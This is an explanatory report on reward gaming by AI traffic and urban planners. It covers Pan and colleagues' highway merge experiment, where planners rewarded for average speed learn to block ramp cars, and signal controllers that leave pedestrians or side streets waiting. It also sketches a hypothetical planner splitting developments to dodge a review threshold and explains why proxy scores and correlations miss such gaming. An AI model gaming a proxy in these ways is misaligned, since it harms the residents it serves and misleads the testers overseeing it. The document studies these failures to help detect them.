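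A 2025 law allows developers to offset excess driving by paying for affordable housing or related infrastructure elsewhere, and the state published guidance for the scheme in *New Assembly Bill (AB) 130 Statewide Vehicle Miles Traveled (VMT) Mitigation Program* (2026). Builders object to the cost. The California Building Industry Association called the fees "a new housing tax families simply cannot afford" (CalMatters, 2025). In its *California Environmental Quality Act Vehicle Miles Traveled Mitigation* (2026), the Office of Land Use and Climate Innovation points out that many urban housing projects are exempt and that agencies can require only feasible measures. An agency can also approve a project with significant impacts if it records its reasons, such as the community's need for the homes.

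An AI planner that maximizes a score has no such discretion, so vehicle miles travelled would be a dangerous goal to give it. Residents also drive less when they lose their jobs or can't afford fuel, and a city where nobody could drive would get a perfect score. The 2018 advisory also lets agencies generally assume that a project with fewer than 110 trips a day has no significant impact. A planner could exploit this exemption by splitting a large development into pieces with 109 trips a day each. California law forbids splitting a project to avoid review, but a simulator would prevent it only if someone had programmed that rule.

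### Keeping a second measure out of training

Training tends to raise the proxy score whether or not residents benefit, so a tester can't detect any of these errors from that score and needs a separate target measure. If the designer adds the target to the reward, the planner will optimize it too and may exploit its faults, so the target will no longer be an independent check. The same problem arises to a lesser degree when a tester trains 100 planners and keeps the one with the best target score, because this selection also optimizes for the target.

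Checking beforehand that the proxy correlates with the target isn't enough to rule out gaming. Pan and colleagues found gaming even when the two had a strong positive correlation. A correlation describes the situations that a particular policy leads to, and training can take the planner into very different ones.

Choosing a target also involves a judgement about welfare. In another simulation by Pan and colleagues, a planner gave insulin to a patient with diabetes. Its proxy was the patient's health risk, but they treated the cost of treatment as the true objective because a poorer patient might choose the cheapest plan. Larger planners lowered the risk but used so much more insulin that treatment cost more. This result is a failure for a patient who puts cost first, but many others would be pleased with it.

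A disagreement between two imperfect measures can still expose gaming if the target is closer than the proxy to the designer's purpose on the point in question. In the highway merge, commute time met that standard although it leaves out noise, cost and safety, because a designer who rewards speed usually wants people to arrive sooner. Testers can also look at individual trips to check that the harm is real.

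Agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence, because both may leave out the same thing. If neither counts pedestrians, a planner can improve both scores by giving pedestrians less time to cross the road. Testers can reduce this risk by holding back several measures that are unlikely to share a fault, such as the longest journeys, pedestrian waiting times and outcomes in the poorest district.

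## Testing whether a stronger planner games its proxy: the highway merge experiment

A tester who withholds a target measure from the planner can still miss a flaw in the proxy if the planner is too weak to exploit it, and a larger planner trained on the same proxy might then behave badly. Pan and colleagues studied this by training planners of different strengths on the same flawed proxies. Later work on gaming in simulated traffic mostly reuses their highway merge simulation.

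### The simulated highway

Pan and colleagues built two road layouts in Flow. In the merge network, cars on a ramp try to join a straight highway. In the bottleneck network, a highway narrows from four lanes to two and then to one. In both, the planner controls only a few cars and observes only those cars and their immediate neighbours, so it can't directly detect a queue further back.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) reports that each run of the merge task lasts 300 steps. At each step the planner receives 50 numbers that describe the traffic and returns ten accelerations, one for each car it can control.

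The proxy and the target measure differ in a single term. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, list the terms and weights for the version with average speed:

proxy = average speed + smoothness + 0.1 × spacing

target = shortness of commutes + smoothness + 0.1 × spacing

Smoothness is higher when cars accelerate gently, and spacing is higher when they keep their distance from the car in front.

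Pan and colleagues trained the traffic planners with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much the policy can change after each batch of runs. They made planners stronger or weaker by varying the size of their neural networks over several orders of magnitude while keeping the task the same. A larger network can represent more complicated rules for when to accelerate and brake.

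### Four traffic proxies

Pan and colleagues tried four flawed proxies in traffic, with these results for larger planners:

| Flaw in the proxy | Kind of error | Did the target measure fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
| Too small a penalty for lane changes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Average speed instead of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
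| Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |

The acceleration result shows that a wrong weight can be harmless. Perhaps harsh acceleration gains a driver little in dense traffic, because the car soon catches up with the one in front and has to brake. Lane changes are different, at least in a bottleneck, where every car in a closing lane has to move over, and each move can make another driver brake.

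Pan and colleagues tested nine proxies across their four simulated settings. With five of them, the target measure fell as planners became stronger, and four of those falls were sudden. Three of the sudden falls occurred in traffic and one in the simulated epidemic.

### Why blocking the ramp pays

Average speed can rise even as the average commute gets longer. Suppose 20 cars on the highway and two on the ramp each have to cover 900 metres. If the ramp cars merge, everyone adjusts a little, and the highway cars average 25 metres per second and the ramp cars 20. If the planner instead holds the ramp cars for the whole 300-second run, the highway cars can average 30.

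| | Ramp cars merge | Planner blocks the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the 20 highway cars | 25 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Speed of the 2 ramp cars | 20 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Average speed | 24.5 m/s | 27.3 m/s |
| Commute of the 20 highway cars | 36 s | 30 s |
| Commute of the 2 ramp cars | 45 s | at least 300 s |
| Average commute | 36.8 s | at least 54.5 s |

Blocking raises the average speed by 11% and lengthens the average commute by 48%. A stopped car's speed can't fall below zero, so keeping it stopped doesn't lower the average speed any further, but its commute grows for as long as it waits. If the run lasted 3,000 seconds, the average speed under blocking would still be 27.3 metres per second, while the average commute would be 300 seconds.

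How commutes are measured also matters. The two blocked cars never arrive, so an average over completed trips would exclude them and come to 30 seconds. Blocking would then look better than merging on both measures.

Whether blocking raises the average speed also depends on the ratio of highway cars to ramp cars. With five ramp cars instead of two and the same speeds, the average would be 24 metres per second with or without blocking. At these speeds, blocking raises the average only if highway cars outnumber ramp cars by more than four to one, so a tester who tried only busy ramps could wrongly conclude that the proxy was safe.

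Ramp meters avoid this harm by keeping the wait short. *Optimizing Traffic in Virtual and Real Space* recommends them for busy highways, to keep travel times short and predictable. Suppose the planner in the example above could hold the ramp cars until a gap appeared and then let them drive at 30 metres per second without slowing anyone. The average commute would be shorter than with ordinary merging as long as the wait was under 75 seconds.

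### A sudden change of behaviour

The planners switched abruptly from merging to blocking as their networks grew, and the target measure dropped sharply when they did. Pan and colleagues call such a change a *phase transition*, a term from physics for changes like water freezing.

A phase transition makes it risky to extrapolate from weaker planners. A tester might train five planners of increasing size, see the target measure hold steady or improve, and then approve a sixth, larger planner that blocks the ramp. Pan and colleagues point out that this is a problem for monitoring and suggest looking for unusual behaviour directly as well as watching scores.

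The experiment doesn't establish why the change is sudden, but one possible reason is that partial blocking produces a lower average speed than either merging or stopping. If the ramp cars crept onto the highway at 10 metres per second and slowed the other cars to 22, the average speed would be 20.9, well below the 24.5 from ordinary merging. The average rises only when the ramp cars stay off the highway altogether. A planner that improves in small steps may therefore never reach the blocking strategy, and one that does reach it would score lower if it blocked only partially.

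### Finer control

Pan and colleagues also varied the planner's capability by changing how precisely it could control the cars, while keeping its network the same size. They rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed amount. If that amount is 1 metre per second squared, for example, an acceleration of 0.4 becomes 0, but if it is 0.1, the acceleration stays at 0.4.

Finer control of the cars left the proxy score about the same but lowered the target measure. In this test, an engineer watching only the proxy would have missed that residents were doing worse. Looking for suspiciously high scores, a natural way to check for gaming, would not have helped because the proxy score did not noticeably rise.

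### Does speed go with short commutes?

In most of the cases where Pan and colleagues found gaming, the proxy and target were positively correlated, but the merge with average speed as the proxy was an exception. They sampled 30 runs from planners early in training and 30 from trained ones, and runs with a higher average speed tended to score worse on the target.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studied the same merge and found a clear positive correlation. The two results are compatible because the researchers sampled different behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues sampled a base policy, a neural network trained to imitate the Intelligent Driver Model. Its cars behave roughly like human drivers and hardly ever stop on a ramp permanently.

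Suppose every car merges normally and only the amount of traffic varies. In light traffic, the average speed might be 28 metres per second and the average commute 32 seconds. In heavy traffic, they might be 15 metres per second and 60 seconds. Faster runs have shorter commutes, so higher speed correlates positively with shorter commutes. Now suppose the amount of traffic stays the same, but the planner merges in some runs and blocks the ramp in others. The runs with a blocked ramp are faster but have longer commutes, so the correlation is negative.

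Pan and colleagues compared the scores of whole runs, while Laidlaw and colleagues compared the rewards for individual actions in particular situations. The two methods could therefore give different figures even for identical driving.

Laidlaw and colleagues build their definition of gaming on this. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates positively with the target under the base policy, and say that gaming occurs when a planner trained on such a proxy does worse on the target than the base policy does. The correlation requirement excludes cases like a designer rewarding a planner for long commutes, where the resulting traffic jam would be bad but it would be odd to say that the planner had gamed anything. The comparison with the base policy excludes a planner that merely fails to improve on human driving.

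By this standard, average speed is a reasonable proxy, and blocking the ramp counts as gaming it. But the standard depends on the base policy. A designer who checks the proxy against recordings of ordinary traffic will find that it correlates with the true objective, because those recordings contain no blocked ramps. Runs by a partly trained planner are a useful second sample because they include mistakes that human drivers don't make.

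### Did the researchers rig the test?

Pan and colleagues wrote the flawed proxies themselves, but their experiment shows more than that a planner follows bad instructions, because engineers use rewards similar to average speed. In *Mixed Traffic Control and Coordination from Pixels* (2023), self-driving vehicles near an on-ramp are meant to reduce stop-and-go waves and increase average speed. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which proposes a way to document rewards, describes a hypothetical highway deployment that rewards keeping traffic close to a desired speed.

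Careful instructions don't guarantee a good reward function either. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, asked a language model to write reward functions for controlling self-driving cars on a highway and for two other tasks. Giving the model an extremely detailed description of the true objective often produced no better results than giving it no description. So reward functions can easily be flawed even when nobody intends them to be.

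No one programmed the blocking strategy. Laidlaw and colleagues started their planner as a copy of the human-like base policy, and it learned to block the ramp when they trained it on average speed. A planner trained on the target measure instead did better than human-like driving, so it is unlikely that the ramp was simply too hard for the planner to handle.

The objection still has some force, because a practising engineer might not use average speed alone. *Autonomous vehicle decision and control through reinforcement learning with traffic flow randomization* (2024) trains a single car to merge in SUMO, and subtracts 0.5 from its reward if it stops. An engineer who added that penalty would have made blocking less attractive, whether or not they had foreseen blocking.

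Small details of the formula can have the same effect. Suppose the reward in the example with 20 highway cars and two ramp cars is for closeness to a desired speed of 30 metres per second. If the designer compares the *average* speed with 30, merging falls short by 5.5 and blocking by only 2.7, so blocking scores better. If the designer instead takes the square root of the sum of the cars' squared shortfalls, the result is 26.5 for merging and 42.4 for blocking, so merging scores better. Squaring makes one very slow car count for more than many slightly slow ones, much as some welfare rules give priority to the worst off. Both formulas reward "driving close to the desired speed", and an engineer could choose either without thinking about ramps.

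The merge experiment is therefore good evidence that a plausible proxy can lead a capable planner to a harmful strategy that nobody programmed. It's much weaker evidence about how often this would happen to engineers who tried to write a good reward and tested it before relying on it.

### Who has repeated the experiment

Laidlaw and colleagues reproduced the blocking strategy and measured its cost. On the target measure, where a score closer to zero is better, these were the median results over five training runs:

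| Planner | Target measure |
|---|---|
| Trained on the target measure | −930 |
| Human-like base policy | −2,280 |
| Trained on average speed | −57,380 |

The planners trained on average speed did about 25 times worse than human-like driving. The exact ratio means little because stuck cars keep adding to the total until the run ends. But the five runs gave similar results, with a standard deviation of 3,530, so the failure wasn't due to one unlucky run.

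These planners had four layers of 512 units, or roughly 800,000 adjustable weights, far fewer than a modern language model has. Laidlaw and colleagues used only this size for traffic, so they confirmed the blocking but didn't test whether it appears suddenly as planners grow. They also adjusted the training settings to make sure gaming would occur, because they wanted to compare ways of preventing it. The five failures in five runs therefore don't show how common blocking is under ordinary settings.

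Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also reported in 2025 that planners rewarded for average speed block the ramp. They used the same network size and built largely on Laidlaw and colleagues' code. Liu and colleagues also reused the environment to compare planners trained with different safeguards. None of this work is fully independent of the original, because it all uses the same simulated road and pair of rewards. An error in the road or the rewards could affect every result.

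Planners that use language models might be even better at this task. *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (2026) compares PPO with PromptPO, which uses a language model as the optimizer. On the traffic task, with a reward function from Pan and colleagues, PromptPO clearly beat the best planner reinforcement learning found with the same amount of simulation. An obvious next experiment is to reward such a planner for average speed and see whether it blocks the ramp, and whether it mentions the stranded cars in its written reasoning.

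Nobody appears to have reported ramp-blocking in a different simulator. The nearest result concerns route choice. *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (2026) simulates commuting on the road networks of Ingolstadt, Germany, with 1,035 vehicles, and Provins, France, with 523. Human drivers first spend 300 simulated days choosing among four routes each. Self-driving cars then join them and learn to choose routes selfishly, which can make the human drivers' journeys longer. As in the merge experiment, self-driving cars get a better score at other people's expense. But here each car pursues its own interest, whereas the planner at the merge maximizes a number meant to represent everyone on the road.

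## Traffic signal control: choosing rewards and checking measurements

Traffic lights are a better place than the highway merge to look for accidental proxy failures, because researchers have trained signal controllers with dozens of different rewards, and most of these researchers wanted to shorten waits rather than study gaming. Their results also show how easily people can draw wrong conclusions from a measurement.

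### How a learned controller runs one junction

*Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control* (Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton, 2020) uses a SUMO model of a real junction in Greater Manchester. The junction has four arms, six incoming lanes and four pedestrian crossings, and the simulated traffic matches three and a half months of sensor data. The controller chooses between three *phases*, which are sets of lights that can safely be green together. One phase serves north–south traffic, another serves east–west traffic, and the third stops every vehicle so that pedestrians can cross.

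The controller receives readings from the last 12 seconds, taken every 0.6 seconds, of how full each lane is, which phase is active and whether anyone has pressed the crossing button. Once a phase has lasted its minimum time, the controller decides every 0.6 seconds whether to extend it or switch. A neural network called a deep Q-network estimates the total future reward of each option, and the controller takes the option with the highest estimate. The reward is a weighted sum of one number for vehicles and one for pedestrians. Training lasts 1,500 simulated half-hours.

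A separate program that imitates the equipment at a real junction enforces minimum green times and safe gaps between phases. It sets no maximum green time, so a phase can stay green indefinitely. The controller also can't tell how long a pedestrian has been waiting, so it can't distinguish someone who pressed the button ten minutes ago from someone who pressed it 13 seconds ago.

Other designs leave the controller less freedom. In *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Zheng, Zang and colleagues, 2019), the controller can only keep the current phase or move to the next one in a fixed order, which is what drivers expect.

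### What the reward can measure

Most designers want to shorten journeys, but they rarely use travel time directly as the reward. *PressLight* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2019) explains that travel time results from a long sequence of decisions and hardly reflects any one of them. If a car takes eight minutes to pass ten junctions, and the controller makes a decision at each junction every five seconds, 960 decisions may have affected the car's journey. Travel time also depends on things that signals don't control, such as how fast cars can go on an empty road.

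Designers therefore reward something they can measure at every step. Suppose a lane has room for 20 cars and holds five. Four of them are stopped at a red light and have waited 30, 20, 10 and 5 seconds. The fifth is approaching at 5 metres per second where the limit is 10. The lane beyond the junction also has room for 20 cars and holds two. The controller last made a decision ten seconds ago. The common measures are then:

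| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Queue length | number of stopped vehicles | 4 |
| Waiting time | W = τ₁ + τ₂ + …, the waits of vehicles now at the junction | 65 s |
| Change in waiting time | W at the last decision − W now | 30 − 65 = −35 s |
| Approximate delay | 1 − (v₁ + … + vₙ) / (n × speed limit) | 1 − 5/50 = 0.9 |
| Throughput | vehicles that crossed since the last decision | 0 |
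| Pressure | share of incoming lane filled − share of outgoing lane filled | 5/20 − 2/20 = 0.15 |

For a whole junction, designers add up the values for each lane, usually taking absolute values first when the measure is pressure. Throughput and change in waiting time can be used directly as rewards, while the other measures need a minus sign.

Papers define their measurements differently. For example, there is no standard for when a slow car counts as stopped. Mei, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *LibSignal*, an open library for comparing signal controllers, warn that this choice can greatly change a controller's measured performance.

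Change in waiting time has an odd property. If early and late rewards count equally, everything between the first measurement and the last cancels out:

(W₀ − W₁) + (W₁ − W₂) + (W₂ − W₃) = W₀ − W₃

A controller could let queues build up for most of a run without losing any reward, as long as the junction was empty at the end. Discounting later rewards reduces this problem, but only slightly if the discount factor γ is close to 1.

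### When shorter queues mean shorter journeys

*A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (2019) describes minimizing queue length as equivalent to minimizing total travel time. Zheng and colleagues proved this for a simplified junction. Suppose N vehicles pass through, and the last one leaves τ seconds after the first arrives. Each second that a vehicle is stopped adds one vehicle to the queue for that second and one second to that vehicle's journey. Adding up the queue over all τ seconds therefore gives the total time lost:

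average travel time = (τ × average queue) / N + road length / free speed

If 100 vehicles pass in 600 seconds and the queue averages five vehicles, they wait a total of 3,000 seconds, or an average of 30 seconds each. If the drive takes 20 seconds without queuing, the average journey takes 50 seconds.

The proof assumes that vehicles are either stopped or moving at full speed, that later rewards count as much as early ones, and that rewards are counted until the last vehicle has left. Many simulations instead stop at a fixed time, so a controller can leave vehicles stranded without receiving the full penalty.

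In a test with steady traffic at one simulated junction, rewarding short queues gave an average travel time of 31.7 seconds. Rewarding low delay gave 105.6 seconds, and rewarding a mixture of the two gave 40.0. Adding delay to the queue reward therefore made travel times longer, even though delay also sounds like a measure of congestion.

### Pressure and max-pressure control

A controller that measures only its own queues may send cars into a road that is already full. Fu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, note more generally that controllers that each maximize their own reward may not improve traffic across the network. Pressure partly addresses this problem by including traffic on the road ahead.

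Max-pressure control is an older rule that involves no learning. At each step it scores every phase and gives green to the one with the highest score:

score = sum over the phase's movements of crossing rate × (vehicles before the junction − vehicles after it)

In an illustration by Wei and colleagues, the green light goes to the direction with the larger difference between the number of cars waiting and the number already on the road beyond. Four cars are waiting to drive south and one is on the road beyond, a difference of 3. One car is waiting to drive west onto an empty road, a difference of 1, so southbound traffic goes first. If instead two cars were waiting to drive south and four were already on the road beyond, the southbound difference would be −2 and westbound traffic would go first.

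The rule is mathematically guaranteed to keep queues across the network bounded on average, under two conditions. Demand must be *admissible*, meaning that some signal plan could serve it in the long run, which excludes long periods of overload. The guarantee also assumes that queued vehicles take up no space, so a queue never blocks the junction behind it.

*PressLight* trains a controller at each junction to minimize pressure. Wei and colleagues argue that the best policy for this reward has the same guarantee. They also drop the condition about physical space, but only for a main road whose side streets have unlimited room. Real side streets fill up, and training doesn't always find the best policy, so the argument supports trying the reward but doesn't guarantee a trained controller's performance.

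Their experiments in CityFlow support the choice of reward. On a road with six junctions, they kept the controller's inputs the same and replaced an earlier mixture of rewards with pressure. Average travel time fell from 200 to 160 seconds in heavy, steady traffic, and from 196 to 185 seconds with a rush-hour peak. In steady one-way traffic, where engineers know the best plan, the controllers learned that plan without being given it. They gave the main road 25 seconds of green and the side streets 15, and timed successive lights so that cars met one green after another.

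Max-pressure control itself did worse than fixed timing on two of the six real roads in the study. On Qingdao Road in Jinan, the average travel time was 567 seconds with max-pressure control and 317 seconds with fixed timing. So even with the guarantee, max-pressure control needs to be tested on the road in question.

Pressure is also a flawed welfare proxy because it measures how unevenly vehicles are spread, not how many there are. If every lane is 90% full, each difference is zero and the junction gets the same perfect score as an empty one. Keeping traffic in that state would be hard while vehicles can leave at the edges of the map, and Wei and colleagues don't report a controller doing so. But a tester who relies on pressure should also count the vehicles.

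### Comparing rewards

In *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control* (2020), Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues first compared rewards at the Manchester junction without pedestrians. For each reward they trained ten controllers, kept the best and tested it in 100 runs at each of three traffic levels. The results therefore overstate the performance an engineer should expect from training a single controller.

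The target measure was the average time that vehicles spent stopped. Controllers rewarded for average speed did better on this measure than controllers rewarded directly for reducing stopped time. In medium traffic, the average wait was 8.6 seconds with the speed reward and 11.9 with the stopped-time reward. In heavy traffic, it was 15.0 and 26.3 seconds. Rewarding throughput gave the worst results at every traffic level, with an average wait of 51 seconds in medium traffic. Rewards based on changes in delay or waiting time, which seven earlier studies had used, were also among the worst.

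One explanation is that stopped time depends partly on what happened earlier, while speed and queue length describe only the present. That dependence would make it harder for the controller to learn which decision earned which reward. Stopped time also excludes crawling cars. A reward can therefore be closer to the designer's goal but worse for training.

Schumacher, Adriano and Giese (2023), in *Challenges in Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-based Traffic Signal Control*, found a similar result for carbon dioxide emissions. They tried to minimize them at one junction, simulated in SUMO for an hour at a time with a decision every five seconds. Controllers rewarded directly for low emissions improved only during the first simulated hour, and they ended with higher emissions than controllers rewarded for traffic speed.

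The researchers also used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, to check whether each reward rose as emissions fell. A useful reward should have a strongly negative correlation with emissions.

| Reward | Correlation with emissions | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| Low emissions | −1.00 | Stuck at fairly high emissions |
| Average speed | −0.83 | Low emissions |
| Short queues | −0.36 | Stuck at fairly high emissions |
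| Little braking | +0.51 | No reduction |
| Short queues and little braking | −0.89 | Lowest emissions |

The braking reward went up when emissions did, perhaps because a car that stays stopped at a red light doesn't brake. Yet braking was useful when combined with queue length. Equal weights worked best in both kinds of traffic the researchers tried, and putting nearly all the weight on either measure worked poorly. Combining queue length with speed helped very little, and the results were good only when queue length had almost no weight.

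Queue length worked well as a reward in Manchester and in the 2019 test by Zheng and colleagues, but poorly here. The studies had different targets, junctions and training settings, so they don't show which reward is best in general. Newer work often keeps the queue reward and changes the controller. For example, *A Parallel Hybrid Action Space Reinforcement Learning Model* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2025) rewards short queues but lets the controller choose both which phase comes next and how long it lasts.

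### Pedestrians who never cross

When Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton added pedestrians to the Manchester junction, they tested 30 rewards. These are some of the average waits in seconds, with two conventional controllers for comparison:

| Reward or rule | Vehicles, normal traffic | Pedestrians, normal traffic | Vehicles, peak traffic | Pedestrians, peak traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay, equal weights | 6.4 | 850 | 8.6 | 850 |
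| Delay, 95% of weight on pedestrians | 7.9 | 26 | 11.4 | 30 |
| Waiting time, equal weights | 7.8 | 41 | 14.7 | 110 |
| Queue length | 7.9 | 16 | 10.7 | 18 |
| Average speed, scaled by demand | 8.2 | 15 | 10.9 | 16 |
| Longest queue first | 6.9 | 196 | 10.0 | 397 |
| Vehicle-actuated control, common in the UK | 10.6 | 38 | 18.7 | 52 |

The delay reward with equal weights gave drivers the shortest waits, but the researchers write that its controller served pedestrians "rarely, if ever". The pedestrian wait of 850 seconds suggests that it hardly served them at all. Each run lasted 1,800 seconds, so pedestrians who arrived at an even rate and never crossed would have waited an average of 900 seconds by the end.

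This is one of the clearest incidental failures in a simulated city. The researchers were looking for a good reward, and equal weights are a natural first choice. This controller would have ranked first in a study that measured only vehicles. Putting 95% of the weight on pedestrians cut their average wait to 26 seconds and delayed each driver by about another 1.5 seconds.

It's less clear that the controller was gaming its reward. Pedestrians' waits counted in the reward, and after several minutes they would have far outweighed the few seconds each driver lost. Serving pedestrians would probably have raised the reward, so the controller may have failed to learn that. Its discount factor, γ, was 0.8, which gave little weight to later rewards. A reward ten decisions away counted for only about a tenth as much as an immediate one, and ten decisions can pass in six seconds.

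A rule that involves no learning can have the same fault. Under longest queue first, the pedestrian phase starts only when the number of pedestrians waiting exceeds the number of vehicles queuing at every sensor. At a busy junction that may take several minutes.

The published formula for the average-speed reward adds a term that grows with pedestrians' waits, so a controller that maximized it as written would get a higher reward by making people wait. The short waits in the results suggest a misprint, but an engineer who copied the formula would accidentally turn a good reward into a serious proxy failure.

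### Fairness between streets

Drivers on a quiet side street are in a similar position to the pedestrians. Under max-pressure control, a single car there creates a pressure of 1 if the road ahead is empty, so it waits while any main-road queue has a higher pressure. The guarantee doesn't help this driver because it limits average queues but not the longest wait.

Queue length also doesn't reflect how waiting time is divided among drivers. Ten drivers who wait 10 seconds each add as much to the total as one driver who waits 100 seconds. A designer can give priority to long waits by subtracting each driver's accumulated wait from the reward every second. The single driver's wait then subtracts 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 points, while the ten drivers' waits together subtract only 550. But this requires sensors that can follow individual vehicles.

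The Manchester results don't show whether side streets suffered, because the researchers report one average for all vehicles. Rewarding average speed worked well there, although the same kind of reward led planners at the highway merge to block the ramp. The cross streets in Manchester carried considerable traffic, so holding them at red would have lowered the average. A street with very few cars would be a harder test, especially if its queue extended beyond the sensors, because cars the sensors can't detect don't lower the measured speed.

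Bus passengers can also be worse off. Idris and Cabri warn that reducing delay alone may encourage people to use private cars, and they tested a controller that gives priority to public transport and emergency vehicles.

### Delay scores that don't measure delay

Approximate delay is convenient because it needs only the current speeds of vehicles. But a lane scores 1 whether it holds one stopped car or 30, and whether they have been there for five seconds or five minutes.

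Mei and colleagues found that this score can disagree with actual delay, which is the time a vehicle has spent on the road minus the time it should have needed. In a CityFlow simulation of a Cologne road with three junctions, one learned controller had an average travel time of 57 seconds and a delay score of 0.27. Another had a longer average travel time, 70 seconds, but a better delay score, 0.21, so a tester who used the score would have chosen it.

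The formula can't give a value above 1, but the published scores for conventional controllers go up to about 7. Those scores presumably come from a different calculation, such as a sum over lanes. Comparing them with the learned controllers' scores would greatly overstate the benefit of learning.

### Trips that never finish

Average travel time depends on which trips are counted, as with the blocked ramp, so it is less safe than it seems. Suppose 100 vehicles approach a junction, 90 on the main road and 10 on a side street. With fair timing, trips take 60 seconds on the main road and 90 seconds on the side street. Another plan keeps the main road's light green throughout, so the side-street vehicles never get through.

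| | Fair timing | Side street starved |
|---|---|---|
| 90 vehicles on the main road | 60 s | 50 s |
| 10 vehicles on the side street | 90 s | 1,800 s on average, and still waiting |
| Mean over finished trips | 63 s | 50 s |
| Mean over all vehicles | 63 s | 225 s |
| Share of trips finished | 100% | 90% |

If only finished trips are counted, starving the side street looks like a 21% improvement. Averaging over all vehicles reveals the harm, but would miss a milder case. If the side-street vehicles got through in 170 seconds, the mean would be 62 seconds, slightly better than with fair timing, even though side-street trips would take almost twice as long. Testers therefore need a separate figure for each approach to the intersection.

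Published results contain examples of this problem. Wang and colleagues noticed that backlogs disappear too early at the end of a simulation, which makes average travel time look too low. They added two measures, the mean travel time of vehicles that arrive and the share of vehicles that arrive within an hour. Neither measure is enough alone. In a simulation of 196 junctions in Manhattan, one controller had a lower mean travel time over finished trips than another (677 seconds against 730), but only 29% of its vehicles arrived, against 49% for the other.

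The results from *LibSignal* show a similar pattern, which Mei and colleagues don't comment on. In one SUMO test, a learned controller called MAPG had an average travel time of 235 seconds, compared with 271 for a fixed plan with 30-second phases. But only 655 vehicles finished their trips under MAPG, compared with 1,546 under the fixed plan. In five of the eight SUMO tests that included MAPG, it had a shorter average travel time than the fixed plan but fewer finished trips and longer queues.

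The two simulators may also count trips differently. At a single Cologne junction, a simple rule got 515 vehicles through in CityFlow and 511 in SUMO, but the reported average travel time was 1,359 seconds in CityFlow and 278 seconds in SUMO. Mei and colleagues recommend that every study report travel time and treat other measures as optional. Given these figures, studies should probably also be required to report the number of finished trips.

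### Do controllers exploit these faults?

There appears to be no documented case of a trained signal controller exploiting a fault in how a simulator counts trips. MAPG did not exploit the faulty average that made it look good. Its reward was based on the number of waiting vehicles, and it did poorly on that measure, with longer queues than the fixed plan.

A controller could still exploit these faults if its reward includes them. If a queue reaches the edge of the map, later vehicles have no room to enter, and if timing starts only when they enter, their wait outside isn't counted. A controller could then improve its average by keeping the entrance blocked.

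SUMO can also remove jammed vehicles from the road, a feature called *teleporting*. If removed vehicles no longer count as waiting, a controller could clear a queue by worsening the jam until SUMO removes the vehicles. Mei and colleagues turned teleporting off to compare SUMO with CityFlow. Testers who leave it on should report how many vehicles SUMO removed.

As a simple precaution, the tester can time every vehicle from its planned departure and keep the simulation running, without new traffic, until the roads are empty. If some vehicles never arrive, the tester can report how many there are and how long they have waited so far.

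### From simulated junctions to real streets

Both Manchester papers say that controllers from this work have since run real traffic, but neither gives measurements from the street, so it's unclear whether waiting times fell, who benefited and what the engineers had to change. The simulation included several real constraints, including sensor limits and minimum green times, which makes the results more relevant than those from an idealized junction.

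Differences between simulators give a rough idea of the error to expect. Mei and colleagues ran the same fixed signal plan on the same 16 junctions in Hangzhou, and the average travel time was 689 seconds in CityFlow and 301 in SUMO. Calibration raised the SUMO figure to only 535. Some of the disagreement comes from driving behaviour. For example, drivers in SUMO, unlike those in CityFlow, sometimes slow down at random as they approach a signal. On real streets, some drivers also change their route in response to the signals, which *PressLight* and the *LibSignal* tests leave out.

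Traffic also changes after training. Zheng and colleagues trained a controller on one day of traffic at a Chinese junction and tested it on the next. It performed well until about 19:00, when the volume changed abruptly in a way that wasn't in the training data, and a traffic jam formed. A version that continued to learn kept journeys short. But Wei and colleagues warn that learning on a real street could be dangerous and costly. For early use, Wang and colleagues propose a more cautious version of their controller that can change the length of a phase by at most five seconds.

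A field trial avoids some faults of simulations, such as vehicles disappearing when a run ends. But a real sensor covers only part of a street, so vehicles queued beyond its range can still be left out of the average. A convincing trial would compare waits on every approach before and after the change, include pedestrians, and check whether traffic had moved to neighbouring streets.

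## Land-use and zoning planners: what their scores reward

A land-use planner decides where schools, parks, offices and homes go. Its mistakes can last for decades, whereas a badly timed traffic light delays people by minutes and an engineer can reset it overnight. For most AI land-use planners, a program calculates the score from the finished map, without simulating residents who could show the harm a plan causes.

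Much of the later work builds on the planner that Zheng, Lin and colleagues trained in *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning* (2023). The planner lays out neighbourhoods as *15-minute cities*, where people can reach everyday services within 15 minutes on foot or by bicycle.

### From a map to a graph

Zheng and colleagues convert the map into a graph, a set of nodes joined by links, because city blocks are too irregular to treat as a regular board like that of chess or Go. Each block of land, stretch of road or plot boundary, and junction becomes a node that stores its type, position and size. A link joins two nodes if the things they represent touch on the map.

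The planner first places land uses, one at a time:

1. A fixed order determines what comes next: hospitals, schools, clinics, recreation, homes, parks, offices and then shops.
2. A graph neural network updates each node's description with information from its neighbours, so the description of a vacant block reflects whether there is a school next door.
3. The planner rates every link between a vacant block and a junction, of which there can be about 4,000, and picks one.
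4. A program with fixed rules cuts a plot out of the block at that junction and adds the new plot and its boundaries to the graph.
5. These steps repeat until the neighbourhood has the required amount of each land use. Any land that remains becomes open space.

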